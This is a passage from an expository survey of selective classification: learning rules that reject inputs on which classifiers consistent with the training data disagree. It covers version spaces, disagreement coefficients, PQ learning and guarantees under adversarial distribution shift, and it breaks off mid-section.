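# Rejecting suspicious inputs when candidate classifiers disagree, and when such rules provably work

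## Why some inputs should be refused, and the terms needed to say so

A classifier is a rule that gives each input a label, such as "explicit" or "acceptable" for a photograph. A learning algorithm builds the rule from training data, which are inputs with their correct labels. Most classifiers label every input, however little it resembles the training data. A classifier with a reject option can instead decline to label an input and leave it to a person or a slower method. One approach is to decline when other classifiers that fit the same training data would give the input a different label.

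Advertisers of illicit products post pornographic pictures on social media and alter them to get past explicit-image filters. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about four million images from two Chinese platforms and found more than 4,000 such pictures. The alterations are crude (noise, blur, a switch to greyscale that defeats any feature based on skin colour), and a person still recognises the pictures at once. Yet 35.6% of them got past all four detectors in the study, including Google's and Yahoo's. This figure overstates how often altered pictures succeed, because the collection held only pictures that had fooled at least one detector, but it shows that detectors from four different companies can all fail on the same input.

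The trouble can also arise without an adversary. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because its training data contained none. The evidence on this is mixed. *COVID-19 Deep Learning Prediction Model Using Publicly Available Radiologist-Adjudicated Chest X-Ray Images* (Che Azemin, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to spot cloudy patches in X-rays without COVID and then tested it on confirmed COVID cases. The network caught 77.3% of them and raised a false alarm on 28.2% of the normal images. *Deep-learning algorithms for the interpretation of chest radiographs* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested a commercial detector built for pneumonia, tuberculosis and other major chest diseases. It found 95.6% of the COVID pneumonias in the sample,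 compared with 91.2% for the radiologists' reports. A classifier can be right about unfamiliar inputs, and a rule that rejected every scan of a new disease would have discarded mostly correct answers here.

Hospitals have sometimes had to turn off a model's alerts altogether. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis predictor's alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID admission, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* leaves open whether the new mix of patients had degraded the model or whether the alerts were accurate but too numerous to handle. Rejecting individual inputs is more selective. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, built a sepsis predictor that marks unfamiliar patients as "indeterminate" and still makes predictions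 for the rest.

Suppose two classifiers both label every training input correctly but disagree on a new input x. Then the training data do not determine the label of x. If there are only two possible labels, exactly one of the classifiers is wrong about x, and the training data give no reason to prefer either. Determining the label requires another labelled example or a further assumption, and without one there is a good case for rejecting x.

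### The terms, on a line of numbers

Suppose the inputs are real numbers, and the correct label is 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it. The **target function** f is the rule that gives every input its correct label. In this example, f assigns 1 to the numbers from 3 to 6. The learner is not given these endpoints, only seven labeled training inputs: 1, 2, 7 and 9 with the label 0, and 3.5, 4 and 5.5 with the label 1.

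Training inputs come from the **training distribution** P, which in this example is uniform over the numbers from 0 to 10. Inputs seen in use come from the **test distribution** Q, which can be any distribution, including one chosen by an adversary. When Q differs from P but f stays the same, the change is a **covariate shift**. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that explicit-image detection often involves covariate shift, because under US law whether an image is illegal depends only on the image. Spammers can change which images appear without changing which of them are illegal. A new law could change f itself, which would not be a covariate shift.

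The **concept class** C is the fixed set of classifiers that the learner considers, here all intervals. The problem is **realizable** if f belongs to C and the labels contain no errors. The **VC dimension** d measures how rich a class is by the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2. Given two points, an interval can contain both, neither, only the left one, or only the right one. But no interval can label three points 1, 0, 1, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

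Empirical risk minimisation (**ERM**) chooses the classifier in C with the fewest errors on the training data. An interval makes no errors on the seven inputs if its left end is above 2 and at most 3.5, and its right end is at least 5.5 and below 7. ERM returns an arbitrary one of these many intervals, such as h = [3.5, 5.5]. Together, the fitting intervals make up the version space. They all label 5 as 1 and 8 as 0, and differ only in two gaps, from 2 to 3.5 and from 5.5 to 7, which form the disagreement region.

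The classifier h is wrong between 3 and 3.5 and between 5.5 and 6, which amounts to 10% of the inputs under P. An adversary who discovers that h mislabels 5.8 can submit it repeatedly and drive the error rate to 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues argue more generally that a classifier that must always answer cannot be guaranteed to make few errors on arbitrary test inputs if someone can find even one input it mislabels.

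A **selective classifier** is a classifier h together with a set S of accepted inputs. It predicts h(x) when x is in S and rejects x otherwise. Two numbers describe its performance under a distribution D:

$$\text{error rate} = \Pr_{x\sim D}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x)\neq f(x)], \qquad \text{rejection rate} = \Pr_{x\sim D}[x\notin S].$$

The error rate is a share of all inputs, not just the accepted ones, so a classifier that rejects everything has an error rate of zero. The error rate therefore has to be reported with the rejection rate. If S leaves out the two gaps, h makes no errors under any Q, but it rejects 30% of inputs from P. That rate falls quickly with more data. With 1,000 training inputs from P, the gaps would typically cover about 0.4% of the range. Under the adversary's Q, where every input is 5.8, the rejection rate with the original seven training inputs is 100%, as it should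 be. Because a high rejection rate on Q can be correct, Goldwasser and colleagues ask for few errors on Q and few rejections on P, a goal they name PQ learning.

A classifier can have a low rejection rate on P and still reject one group more often than others. The same authors warn against using the approach to classify gender from photographs. Commercial systems have been highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the training images were mostly of light-skinned people, and a selective classifier might reject those faces instead of misclassifying them. They would prefer that developers collect more diverse data or, in some cases, not use machine learning at all.

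The example becomes harder if all seven training labels are 0. This can arise in practice, since a platform may want to catch illegal images without having any to train on. For any new number, some tiny interval contains it and none of the training inputs, so the classifiers that fit the training data disagree about every new input. Rejecting whenever they disagree would reject every new input, including those from P.

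Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at the unlabelled test inputs first. Their rule uses a chosen number k. Wherever more than k test inputs fall between two neighbouring training inputs (or beyond the outermost one), it rejects that whole stretch, and it predicts 0 everywhere else. The target is a single interval that avoids all the training inputs, so it must fit inside one stretch. The rule makes no errors if it rejected that stretch, and at most k if it accepted it, because an accepted stretch contains at most k test inputs. A method that examines the unlabelled test inputs before deciding about them is called **transductive**. It suits a platform that can process images in batches. A platform that must answer at once can still run the check every night and send the rejected images to a moderator.

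How much the data leave open also depends on the class. If C also contains unions of two intervals, the original seven labels leave every number outside the training set undetermined, because a second interval can lie between 7 and 9, for example, or a gap can open between 4 and 5.5. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the same effect with rectangles in the plane. Some queries have a determined label when the rectangles must be parallel to the axes but become undetermined when the rectangles may tilt. A class can also be too small, since agreement is evidence only to the extent that the class contains the target. If the true label were also 1 between 20 and 30, every single interval that fits the data would still assign 0 to the number 25, so the intervals would agree on the wrong label.

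### Disagreement, low confidence and low density

Disagreement is one of the newer reasons for rejecting an input. Goldwasser and colleagues trace selective classification to Chow's work on character recognition in 1957, and Chow and Hellman both published on the subject in 1970. Chow's rule rejects an input when confidence in both labels is too low. Let p be the probability that the input has the positive label, and let a rejection incur a loss of c, where a wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and c is below one half. Predicting "positive" has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is lower than c when p is above 1 − c. Predicting "negative" has an expected loss of p, which is lower than c when p is below c. The rule therefore rejects when p is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), it rejects when p is between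 0.2 and 0.8.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey, sorts the reasons for rejection into ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity covers regions where the labels are partly random, or where the target lies outside the concept class. Novelty covers inputs too unlike the training data. The number 5.8 in the interval example fits neither category. Its label is not random, the target is an interval and so belongs to the concept class, and 5.8 sits between two training inputs in the middle of P. Its label is uncertain because there are too few training examples to determine where the interval ends.

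Hüllermeier and Waegeman use two questions to illustrate the difference between randomness and ignorance. Will this coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean "head" or "tail"? Someone who knows no Swahili might put both at fifty-fifty, but could look up only the second answer. Disagreement between classifiers that fit the data comes from ignorance, and more labelled data can remove it.

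In practice, the p in Chow's rule is an estimate, usually from one trained model, so an input can receive a confident label and still be undetermined. If every truck in the training photographs is large and red and every car is small and blue, a classifier that uses only colour fits them perfectly, and so does one that uses only size. Given a large blue vehicle, the colour classifier may return "car" with 99% confidence and the size classifier "truck" with 99% confidence. Each score measures how clearly the input falls on one side of that classifier's boundary, not whether the data could have supported a different boundary.

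Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of neural network almost always gives high-confidence predictions far from its training data. These networks are piecewise linear, so the gap between the class scores eventually keeps growing along a straight path outwards. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image models with confidence thresholds that let through 95% of familiar images. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also got through. Low confidence can also wrongly flag familiar inputs, since the same study found that models are unusually uncertain about ordinary training-type photographs that show several objects.

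Low density means that P rarely or never produces inputs like x. It neither implies disagreement nor follows from it. The number 1,000 has density zero under P, but every interval that fits the original seven inputs labels it 0, so there is no reason to reject it if the target is an interval. The number 5.8 has as high a density as any input, yet it is undetermined. Density also depends on the units of measurement. Stretching one part of the line and squeezing another changes the density there, but intervals remain intervals, so the classifiers disagree about the same inputs as before.

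Density is also hard to estimate. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher density to pictures of house numbers than to the training images. Many detectors therefore measure distance from the training data in a network's internal features instead. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether such a detector could pick out dogs. It scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, because the training task had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats.

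Li and colleagues extend their criticism to ensembles, which are groups of separately trained networks whose spread of answers is used to measure ignorance. They argue that uncertainty about the model vanishes with unlimited training data, even though inputs from outside the training distribution still exist. In their demonstration, this uncertainty did shrink, and detection got worse. Their argument challenges the usual view, as in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), that this kind of uncertainty should peak on such inputs.

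The objection is sound if the aim is to detect foreign inputs as such. It has less force if the aim is to avoid wrong labels, since a foreign input with a settled label, like 1,000 above, is safe to accept. (This doesn't extend to an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Neither label is correct, so no target function of the kind defined here covers it.) The demonstration also used a very small class, a single linear layer on fixed features, where enough data determines the label of every input. In richer classes, as *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) points out, several classifiers can be equally good on the whole training distribution and still give different predictions outside it. More data from P will not remove that disagreement.

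Recent measurements suggest that the choice between confidence and disagreement matters in practice. *probly* (2026) compares many uncertainty measures on image classifiers. Ensembles clearly beat a single model's score at spotting images from outside the training distribution, but had no such clear lead at withholding predictions that were likely to be wrong on familiar images.

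## The region where classifiers that fit the training data disagree

Write the training data as n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with their correct labels f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). The **version space** V is the set of all classifiers in the concept class C that make no error on them:

$$V=\{c\in C:\ c(x_i)=f(x_i)\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,n\}.$$

The **disagreement region** is the set of inputs on which at least two of these classifiers differ:

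$$\mathrm{DIS}(V)=\{x:\ c(x)\neq c'(x)\ \text{ for some } c,c'\in V\}.$$

The simplest rejection rule picks any h in V, predicts h(x) outside the disagreement region and rejects everything inside it. If the problem is realizable, this rule never makes an error. The proof takes three lines:

1. The target f belongs to C and fits the training data, so f is in V.
2. If x lies outside DIS(V), all classifiers in V give x the same label, and both h and f are in V.
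3. Therefore h(x) = f(x).

The proof doesn't use P or Q, so an adversary who knows the training data, h and f can choose x last and still not cause an error. But the first line of the proof requires realizability. A single wrong training label can remove f from V, and then the rule may misclassify inputs it accepts.

In another interval example, the training data has label 1 at 3, 4 and 6 and label 0 at 1 and 9. Intervals that fit this data disagree everywhere between 1 and 3 and between 6 and 9, so the rule rejects inputs there. It predicts 1 from 3 to 6, and 0 at or below 1 and at or above 9.

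In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) test one input x at a time, without listing every classifier in V. They add x to the training data with label 1 and look for a classifier that fits, then do the same with label 0, and reject x if both searches succeed. For x = 5, the search with label 0 fails because no interval contains 4 and 6 but leaves out 5. For linear classifiers, each search is a standard check of whether a flat boundary can separate two sets of points.

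El-Yaniv and Wiener call the rule the consistent selective strategy, and they prove that no other rule with the same guarantee accepts more. Suppose some rule accepts an x in the disagreement region and predicts 1. Some classifier in V assigns 0 to x, and it could be the target because it would have produced the same training labels. If it is the target, the prediction is wrong. This argument assumes that the rule must never be wrong on an input it accepts. Rejectron, the rule that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, rejects less because it tolerates a small error rate.

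### When the rule rejects every new input

As in the earlier example with seven negative labels, the rule rejects every unseen input whenever all the training labels are 0. More data makes this less likely for a given target, but no sample size prevents it for all targets. If P is uniform and the target interval contains a share w of the inputs, all n training labels are 0 with probability (1 − w)ⁿ. This probability is about 37% when w = 1/n and n is large, and it approaches 100% as the interval shrinks.

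The demand for zero errors dates from Rivest and Sloan's *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (1988). They wanted a program that outputs "yes", "no" or "I don't know", whose "yes" and "no" are always correct, and which with high probability outputs "I don't know" only rarely. Their running example is the tax definition of a dependent, which is too complicated to learn at once. A teacher splits it into simple parts, such as "under 19 or in college", and teaches one part per lesson. For each part, the learner keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples and treats the part's value as known only where all the candidates agree. The finished program may output "I don't know" for a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, but it won't misclassify her. It can also identify which part caused the uncertainty, so the learner can ask the teacher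 for more examples of that part.

The method is practical because the number of candidate formulas for each part is polynomial in the size of the problem. Richer classes are much harder. Goldwasser and colleagues credit Kivinen (1990), in *Reliable and Useful Learning with Uniform Probability Distributions*, with showing that rectangles require exponentially many examples even when P is uniform. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, states that for general distributions no finite number of examples is enough for rectangles. According to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019), even relaxed versions of the requirement can need exponentially many examples.

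Kivinen also shows that a polynomial number of examples is too few for rules of the form "attributes 2, 5 and 9 are all present". A calculation with 100 attributes suggests why. Suppose each attribute is present or absent with equal probability, and the target requires all 100, so practically every training label is 0. For a new input x, the rule requiring exactly x's attributes assigns 1 to x, and it fits the data unless some training input has all of those attributes. A random training input has all the attributes of a random x with probability (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. After a billion training examples, the zero-error rule would still reject more than 99.9% of new inputs, even though a classifier that always answered 0 would almost never be wrong.

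### How fast the region shrinks

For a finite class, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{rejection rate under } P\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\left(|C|\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where |C| is the number of classifiers in the class. To see why, take any group of classifiers whose disagreement region has probability above ε under P. If a training input falls in that region, at least one member of the group mislabels it and drops out of V. The whole group therefore survives n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. There are at most 2^|C| groups, so the probability that any of them survives whole is at most 2^|C| · e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound, because V is itself one of the groups.

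With 100 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the rejection rate is 0.72%. The corresponding standard bound on the error rate of a classifier that always answers is 0.076%, and it grows only with the logarithm of |C|. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that the rejection bound's growth with |C| itself is unavoidable in general. In their example, each classifier assigns 1 to a different input and 0 to all others, so an example with the label 0 eliminates at most one classifier. For large classes, the rejection rate is then within a factor of about six of the upper bound, with probability at least δ.

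Infinite classes have no such general guarantee, even when their VC dimension is small. El-Yaniv and Wiener place P on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, with a straight line between them as the target. Any unseen point on an arc sticks out beyond the chord between neighbouring training points. A line can therefore separate it from the training points on its arc and still label every training point correctly. The rule rejects every new input from P, however many training examples there are, although lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3.

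Much of this depends on how many training examples are needed to determine V. In the interval example, deleting the example at 4 leaves V unchanged, so the other four examples determine it. When all the labels are 0, deleting any example enlarges V, so all n are needed, as they are on the arcs. El-Yaniv and Wiener bound the rejection rate in terms of this number, and the bound is useful when the number grows much more slowly than n.

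This happens for linear classifiers when P is a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds of points), because only the outermost points with each label constrain the boundary. In k dimensions, the rejection rate is then at most of order (log n)^(k²)/n for a fixed δ. This bound tends to zero as n grows, but it rises quickly with k. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million examples is about 4% in two dimensions, but it exceeds 100% in three and so guarantees nothing. The actual rejection rate may be much lower.

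### The disagreement coefficient

Two classifiers can each be wrong on only 1% of inputs and be wrong in different places. A large collection of such classifiers could disagree almost everywhere. Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this effect in 2007, the **disagreement coefficient**. Let B(f, r) be the set of classifiers in C that differ from f on at most a share r of the inputs from P. Then

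$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\sup_{r\ge\varepsilon}\ \frac{\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\in \mathrm{DIS}(B(f,r))]}{r}.$$

The simplest example is the class of thresholds, which assign 1 to every number at or above some point. Let P be uniform from −1/2 to 1/2, with the target's threshold at 0. A classifier that differs from the target on at most a fraction r of inputs has its threshold between −r and r. These classifiers disagree on an interval of length 2r, so the coefficient is 2.

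For intervals, the coefficient depends on the share w of inputs that the target contains. If r is below w, either end of the interval can move by r in either direction, so the disagreement region is 4r and the ratio is 4. Once r reaches w, B(f, r) also includes tiny intervals anywhere on the line, because such an interval differs from the target on little more than a share w of the inputs. The disagreement region then covers all inputs, and the ratio at r = w is 1/w. For small ε, the coefficient is the larger of 4 and 1/w. A target that contains 1% of the inputs has a coefficient of 100, and for an empty target the coefficient grows without limit as ε shrinks.

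With enough data, every classifier in V is within ε of the target, so the rejection rate under P is at most θ(ε) · ε. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) uses the same coefficient to bound the rejection rate when no classifier in the class is perfect.

Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, adapt the coefficient to a test distribution that differs from P. They still use P to decide which classifiers are close to f, because the training data come from P, but they measure the disagreement region under Q:

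$$\Theta_{P\to Q}(\varepsilon)=\sup_{r\ge\varepsilon}\ \frac{\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in \mathrm{DIS}(B(f,r))]}{r}.$$

If n is at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, the expected rejection rate under Q is at most Θ · ε + δ. In the threshold example, making Q uniform on [−1, 1] halves its density near the threshold and lowers the coefficient from 2 to 1. Making Q uniform on [−0.01, 0.01] raises the coefficient to 100. These changes affect only the rejection rate, and the rule makes no errors in either case.

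### Reliable regions for linear separators

Balcan and colleagues also consider an adversary who moves a natural input a limited distance. Their learner attaches a radius to each prediction. The prediction is correct as long as the target belongs to C and the adversary moved the input by less than the radius. The **robustly reliable region** at level η is the set of inputs that receive a radius of at least η.

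The largest possible region depends on which label counts as correct. If it is the true label of the input as received, the region is everything outside DIS(V) at every level η, because the distance moved is irrelevant. If it is the label the input had before the adversary moved it, every point the input could have come from must also lie outside DIS(V) and have the same label. In the interval example, 4.5 has a radius of 1.5, because every number less than 1.5 away lies between 3 and 6. The number 3.1 has a radius of only 0.1. Balcan and colleagues prove that these regions are the largest that any learner can guarantee. They contrast this with certified robustness, which guarantees only that small changes to the input do not change the prediction, so a classifier that gives every input the same label has it everywhere.

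The main examples are linear separators through the origin in k dimensions, with P and Q both centred at the origin, equally spread in every direction, and log-concave. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function, as it is for a Gaussian. P and Q may otherwise differ. Under these conditions, the coefficient from P to Q is at most of order √k · log(k/ε), so the rejection rate under Q goes to zero as the training data grow. A weaker bound covers some test distributions with heavier tails. The example with two arcs, where the zero-error rule rejects everything, does not satisfy the conditions on P.

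P and Q need not overlap. If P is uniform on a sphere of radius 1 and Q is uniform on a sphere of radius 2, both centred at the origin, the coefficient is the same as for P alone, because a separator through the origin gives x and 2x the same label. The total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at its maximum here because the spheres are disjoint. From that distance alone, one would expect nothing learned from P to carry over to Q.

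Balcan and colleagues also let the centre of Q move by a distance m while an adversary moves each input by up to η. If the aim is the true label of the received input, the share of Q that the adversary cannot push into the disagreement region is at least

$$1-2(\eta+m)-\tilde O(\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon),$$

where the last term hides logarithmic factors and shrinks with more data. The loss from η makes sense, since inputs near the true boundary can always be pushed up to it. The loss from m looks like a by-product of the proof. Without an adversary, the disagreement region is a wedge around the true boundary that becomes thinner as data accumulate, and its probability under the shifted Q goes to zero too. The stated bound nevertheless guarantees nothing once the centre has moved by half a standard deviation.

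### Asking for a label instead of rejecting

Active learning uses the same region to choose which inputs to have labelled. Hanneke's coefficient was originally a tool for counting the labels an active learner needs. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that their test with two added labels closely resembles a selective sampling method that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994. In that method, the learner requests the label of x when the rejection rule would refuse to predict. If all classifiers in V agree on x, its label would eliminate none of them, so the learner has no reason to request it.

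Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992, draws classifiers at random from V instead of doing the full search, and asks for a label when they disagree. If 1% of V assigns 1 to x and the rest assigns 0, two random draws disagree only about 2% of the time. An active learner loses little by skipping x, because its label would probably eliminate only 1% of V. A rejection rule based on two draws would usually accept x. The target may be in the 1%, so the rule would lose the zero-error guarantee.

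An active learner can request other information besides labels. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) notes that zero-error learning from labels alone often needs an infeasible or even infinite number of examples, and gives efficient algorithms that use richer queries. One such query is a comparison of two inputs to find which lies further towards the positive side of the boundary.

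## What a rejection rule can promise when test inputs are arbitrary

The zero-error rule is safe under every test distribution Q, but it may reject every new input even when Q equals the training distribution P. A more useful guarantee would tolerate a few errors in exchange for limiting unnecessary rejections. Two impossibility arguments show that any such guarantee requires a learner that can reject inputs and that sees unlabelled test inputs before deciding what to reject.

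### Why the learner must be able to reject

The argument against always answering has three premises:

1. P and Q are arbitrary, so Q may produce inputs that P never produces.
2. The concept class C contains two classifiers that agree on every input from P but differ on a share s of the inputs from Q.
3. The learner must label every input.

Either classifier could be the target, and the learner cannot tell which, because the training labels and the unlabelled inputs from Q would be the same in both cases. Wherever the two classifiers differ, the learner's h agrees with only one of them, so for at least one of the two targets, h has an error rate of at least s/2 under Q. More training data doesn't help, because P never produces inputs on which the classifiers differ.

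*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example with four points in the plane. The classifiers are lines through the origin, with label 1 on one side. The training distribution P produces only a point u and its mirror image −u, while the test distribution Q produces u, −u, v and −v equally often. Every line puts v and −v on opposite sides, but the labels of u and −u don't determine which of the two has label 1. The possible targets differ on half of Q, so a learner that always answers has an error rate of at least 25% for one of them. A selective classifier can avoid all errors by rejecting v and −v.

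Without realizability, learning can fail even when P and Q look almost identical. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with twelve points on a line, alternating between P and Q. The six points from P are labeled 0 and the six from Q are labeled 1. In any interval, the numbers of points from P and Q differ by at most one, and each distribution has a threshold that classifies it perfectly. Yet any threshold that fits P misclassifies at least five of the six points from Q.

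A common way to avoid this impossibility is to assume that Q(x) is at most M times P(x) for every input x. The error rate under Q is then at most M times the error rate under P, so rejection is unnecessary. But the assumption excludes new diseases and most adversaries. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the impossibility argument to programs that imitate an expert's actions. If the situations in the test environment are entirely different from those in training, no number of training demonstrations determines what the expert would do in them.

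### Why the learner must see test inputs

Now suppose the learner may reject inputs but must fix h and the accepted set S before seeing any test inputs. An adversary can then repeat any accepted input that h mislabels, as with 5.8 in the first interval example. The zero-error rule accepts no such input, but it may reject everything.

Intervals show that a learner cannot, from training data alone, guarantee both that it accepts most inputs from P and that it makes few errors on Q. Let P be uniform from 0 to 10. An adversary picks a tiny interval at random as the target and lets Q produce only its midpoint. The training inputs almost certainly miss the interval, so their labels are all 0 and give no hint of where it lies. If S accepts 95% of inputs from P, it contains the midpoint with probability about 95%. The learner will probably label that point 0, which is wrong. It could avoid this only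 by predicting 1 over much of the line, but then it would make many errors if the target were empty and Q were equal to P. More training data does not help, because the adversary can choose a shorter interval.

A learner given the test inputs in advance would detect that they all fall between the same two training inputs, and the counting rule described earlier would reject that interval.

Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2020 on SelectiveNet, a neural network with a built-in reject option that uses no unlabelled test inputs. They trained it on eight handwritten letters. Half of the adversarial test set was ordinary letters, and the other half was 3,000 near-copies of one misclassified example of each letter. SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the adversarial set. (The higher figure presumably covers only the near-copies, since ordinary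 letters made up half of that set.)

Unlabelled test inputs matter even for learners that cannot reject. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a setting where no amount of labelled training data can replace them. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that unlabelled test inputs can substitute for many labels. But without rejection, the total number of inputs needed can grow without limit as the input space grows, even under strong assumptions about P and Q.

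### The definition of PQ learning

Write rej for the rejection rate and err for the error rate, with the distribution as a subscript. A PQ learner receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns a classifier h and an accepted set S. Goldwasser and colleagues require that for all distributions P and Q and every target f in C,

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{rej}_P(S)+\mathrm{err}_Q(h,S)\le\varepsilon\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

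The probability is over the random training and test inputs. The learner must run in polynomial time, and the n it needs may grow only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. An adversary may know P, f and the learning algorithm when choosing Q, but must choose it before the training inputs are drawn.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) also sets separate limits for errors and rejections, and adds terms for noisy labels. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares PQ learning with TDS learning, in which the learner accepts or rejects the whole test distribution.

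The definition limits rejections only on P because rejecting all of Q is correct when the training data do not determine any of the labels on Q. The limit on P still excludes the trivial solution of rejecting everything. Developers can also check the rejection rate on P with held-out training inputs, but measuring the error rate on Q requires test labels.

### From rejections on P to rejections on Q

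A reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues objected that the rejection rate on Q might still be large. Lemma 4.1 of the paper bounds this rate in two ways that hold for any accepted set S.

The first limit uses the total variation distance, which is the total amount by which Q exceeds P:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sum_x \max\big(Q(x)-P(x),\,0\big),\qquad \mathrm{rej}_Q(S)\le \mathrm{rej}_P(S)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

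To prove the inequality, we draw x from P and keep it with probability min(1, Q(x)/P(x)). Otherwise we replace it with an input from the region where Q exceeds P, chosen with probability proportional to the excess. The result x′ has distribution Q, and the probability of a replacement is TV(P, Q). If S rejects x′, then either S rejects x or x′ is a replacement, so the probability that S rejects x′ is at most the probability that it rejects x plus TV(P, Q).

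Suppose 90% of a hospital's scans still come from P and 10% show a disease that P never produced. The total variation distance between P and the hospital's distribution is 0.1. If S rejects 2% of scans from P, it rejects at most 12% of the hospital's scans. The bound is nearly exact here, because a rule that also rejects every scan of the new disease rejects 11.8% of the hospital's scans.

The other part of the lemma concerns inputs that Q produces at most Λ times as often as P:

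$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[x\notin S\ \text{and}\ Q(x)\le\Lambda P(x)\big]\ \le\ \Lambda\cdot \mathrm{rej}_P(S).$$

The left side is the sum of Q(x) over the rejected inputs with Q(x) ≤ ΛP(x). Replacing each Q(x) with ΛP(x) cannot decrease the sum, and the new sum is at most Λ times the rejection rate on P.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use an example in which P is uniform from −1 to 1 and Q is uniform from 0 to 1. Q is twice as dense as P between 0 and 1, so Λ is 2. If S rejects 2% of P, it rejects at most 4% of Q. The total variation distance is 0.5, so the other bound guarantees only that S rejects at most 52% of Q.

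The gap can be even wider. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, the training photographs show 100 mushroom species equally often. The test photographs show nine of those species and one new one, also equally often. The total variation distance is 0.91, but if S rejects nothing from P, it can reject at most the new species, which is 10% of Q.

The definition does not limit errors on P, but a PQ learner can be used to limit them too. Goldwasser and colleagues run it on a test set drawn half from P and half from Q, with a target of ε/2. The error rates on P and Q add up to twice the error rate on the mixture, so the sum of those two rates and the rejection rate on P stays below ε.

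If the learner knew P and Q exactly, it could reject every input x with P(x) < εQ(x). It would then reject less than a fraction ε of inputs from P, and its error rate on Q would be at most 1/ε times the error rate of h on P. But the learner may be able to infer very little about P and Q from samples. In the worst case, even distinguishing P = Q from the case where P and Q don't overlap takes about √N samples, where N is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that is about 10¹¹⁸ samples.

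### An adversary who has seen the classifier

In the PQ definition, Q cannot depend on the particular h that the learner found. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a transductive version with a stronger, "white-box" adversary. The moves come in this order:

1. The learner draws n labelled training inputs from P and chooses h.
2. Nature draws n natural test inputs z₁, …, zₙ from P.
3. The adversary replaces as many of them as it likes with arbitrary inputs. It knows the training data, the natural test inputs, f, h and the learner's code, and has unlimited computing power.
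4. The learner sees the resulting test set without labels and chooses S.

The target f still determines the correct labels. The learner must accept and misclassify less than a fraction ε of the final test set, and less than a fraction ε of the natural test inputs may lie outside S. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training inputs and the natural test inputs, both limits must hold for every test set the adversary could construct. Rejectron meets this definition and the PQ definition, with ε of order √(d/n) up to logarithmic factors.

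A **false rejection** is the rejection of a test input that the adversary left unchanged. Suppose there are 10,000 natural test inputs, the adversary replaces 3,000 of them, and ε is 2%. The learner then makes at most 200 errors and at most 200 false rejections. It may reject up to 3,200 inputs, because rejecting a replaced input never counts as a false rejection, even if h would have labelled it correctly.

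Another objection from the same review process was that an adversary who knows h should also know S and attack inside it. In the transductive version, the learner chooses S only after the adversary has submitted the test set. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can still work out which S each test set would produce, but the guarantee covers this case because it holds for all test sets at once. It does not cover new inputs that the adversary submits after learning S. The learner would have to treat those as a new test set and choose S again.

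### A price for every rejection

In Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs a fixed price α, as in Chow's rule. Set aᵢ = 1 if the learner rejects the test input xᵢ, and aᵢ = 0 otherwise. The loss on n test inputs is

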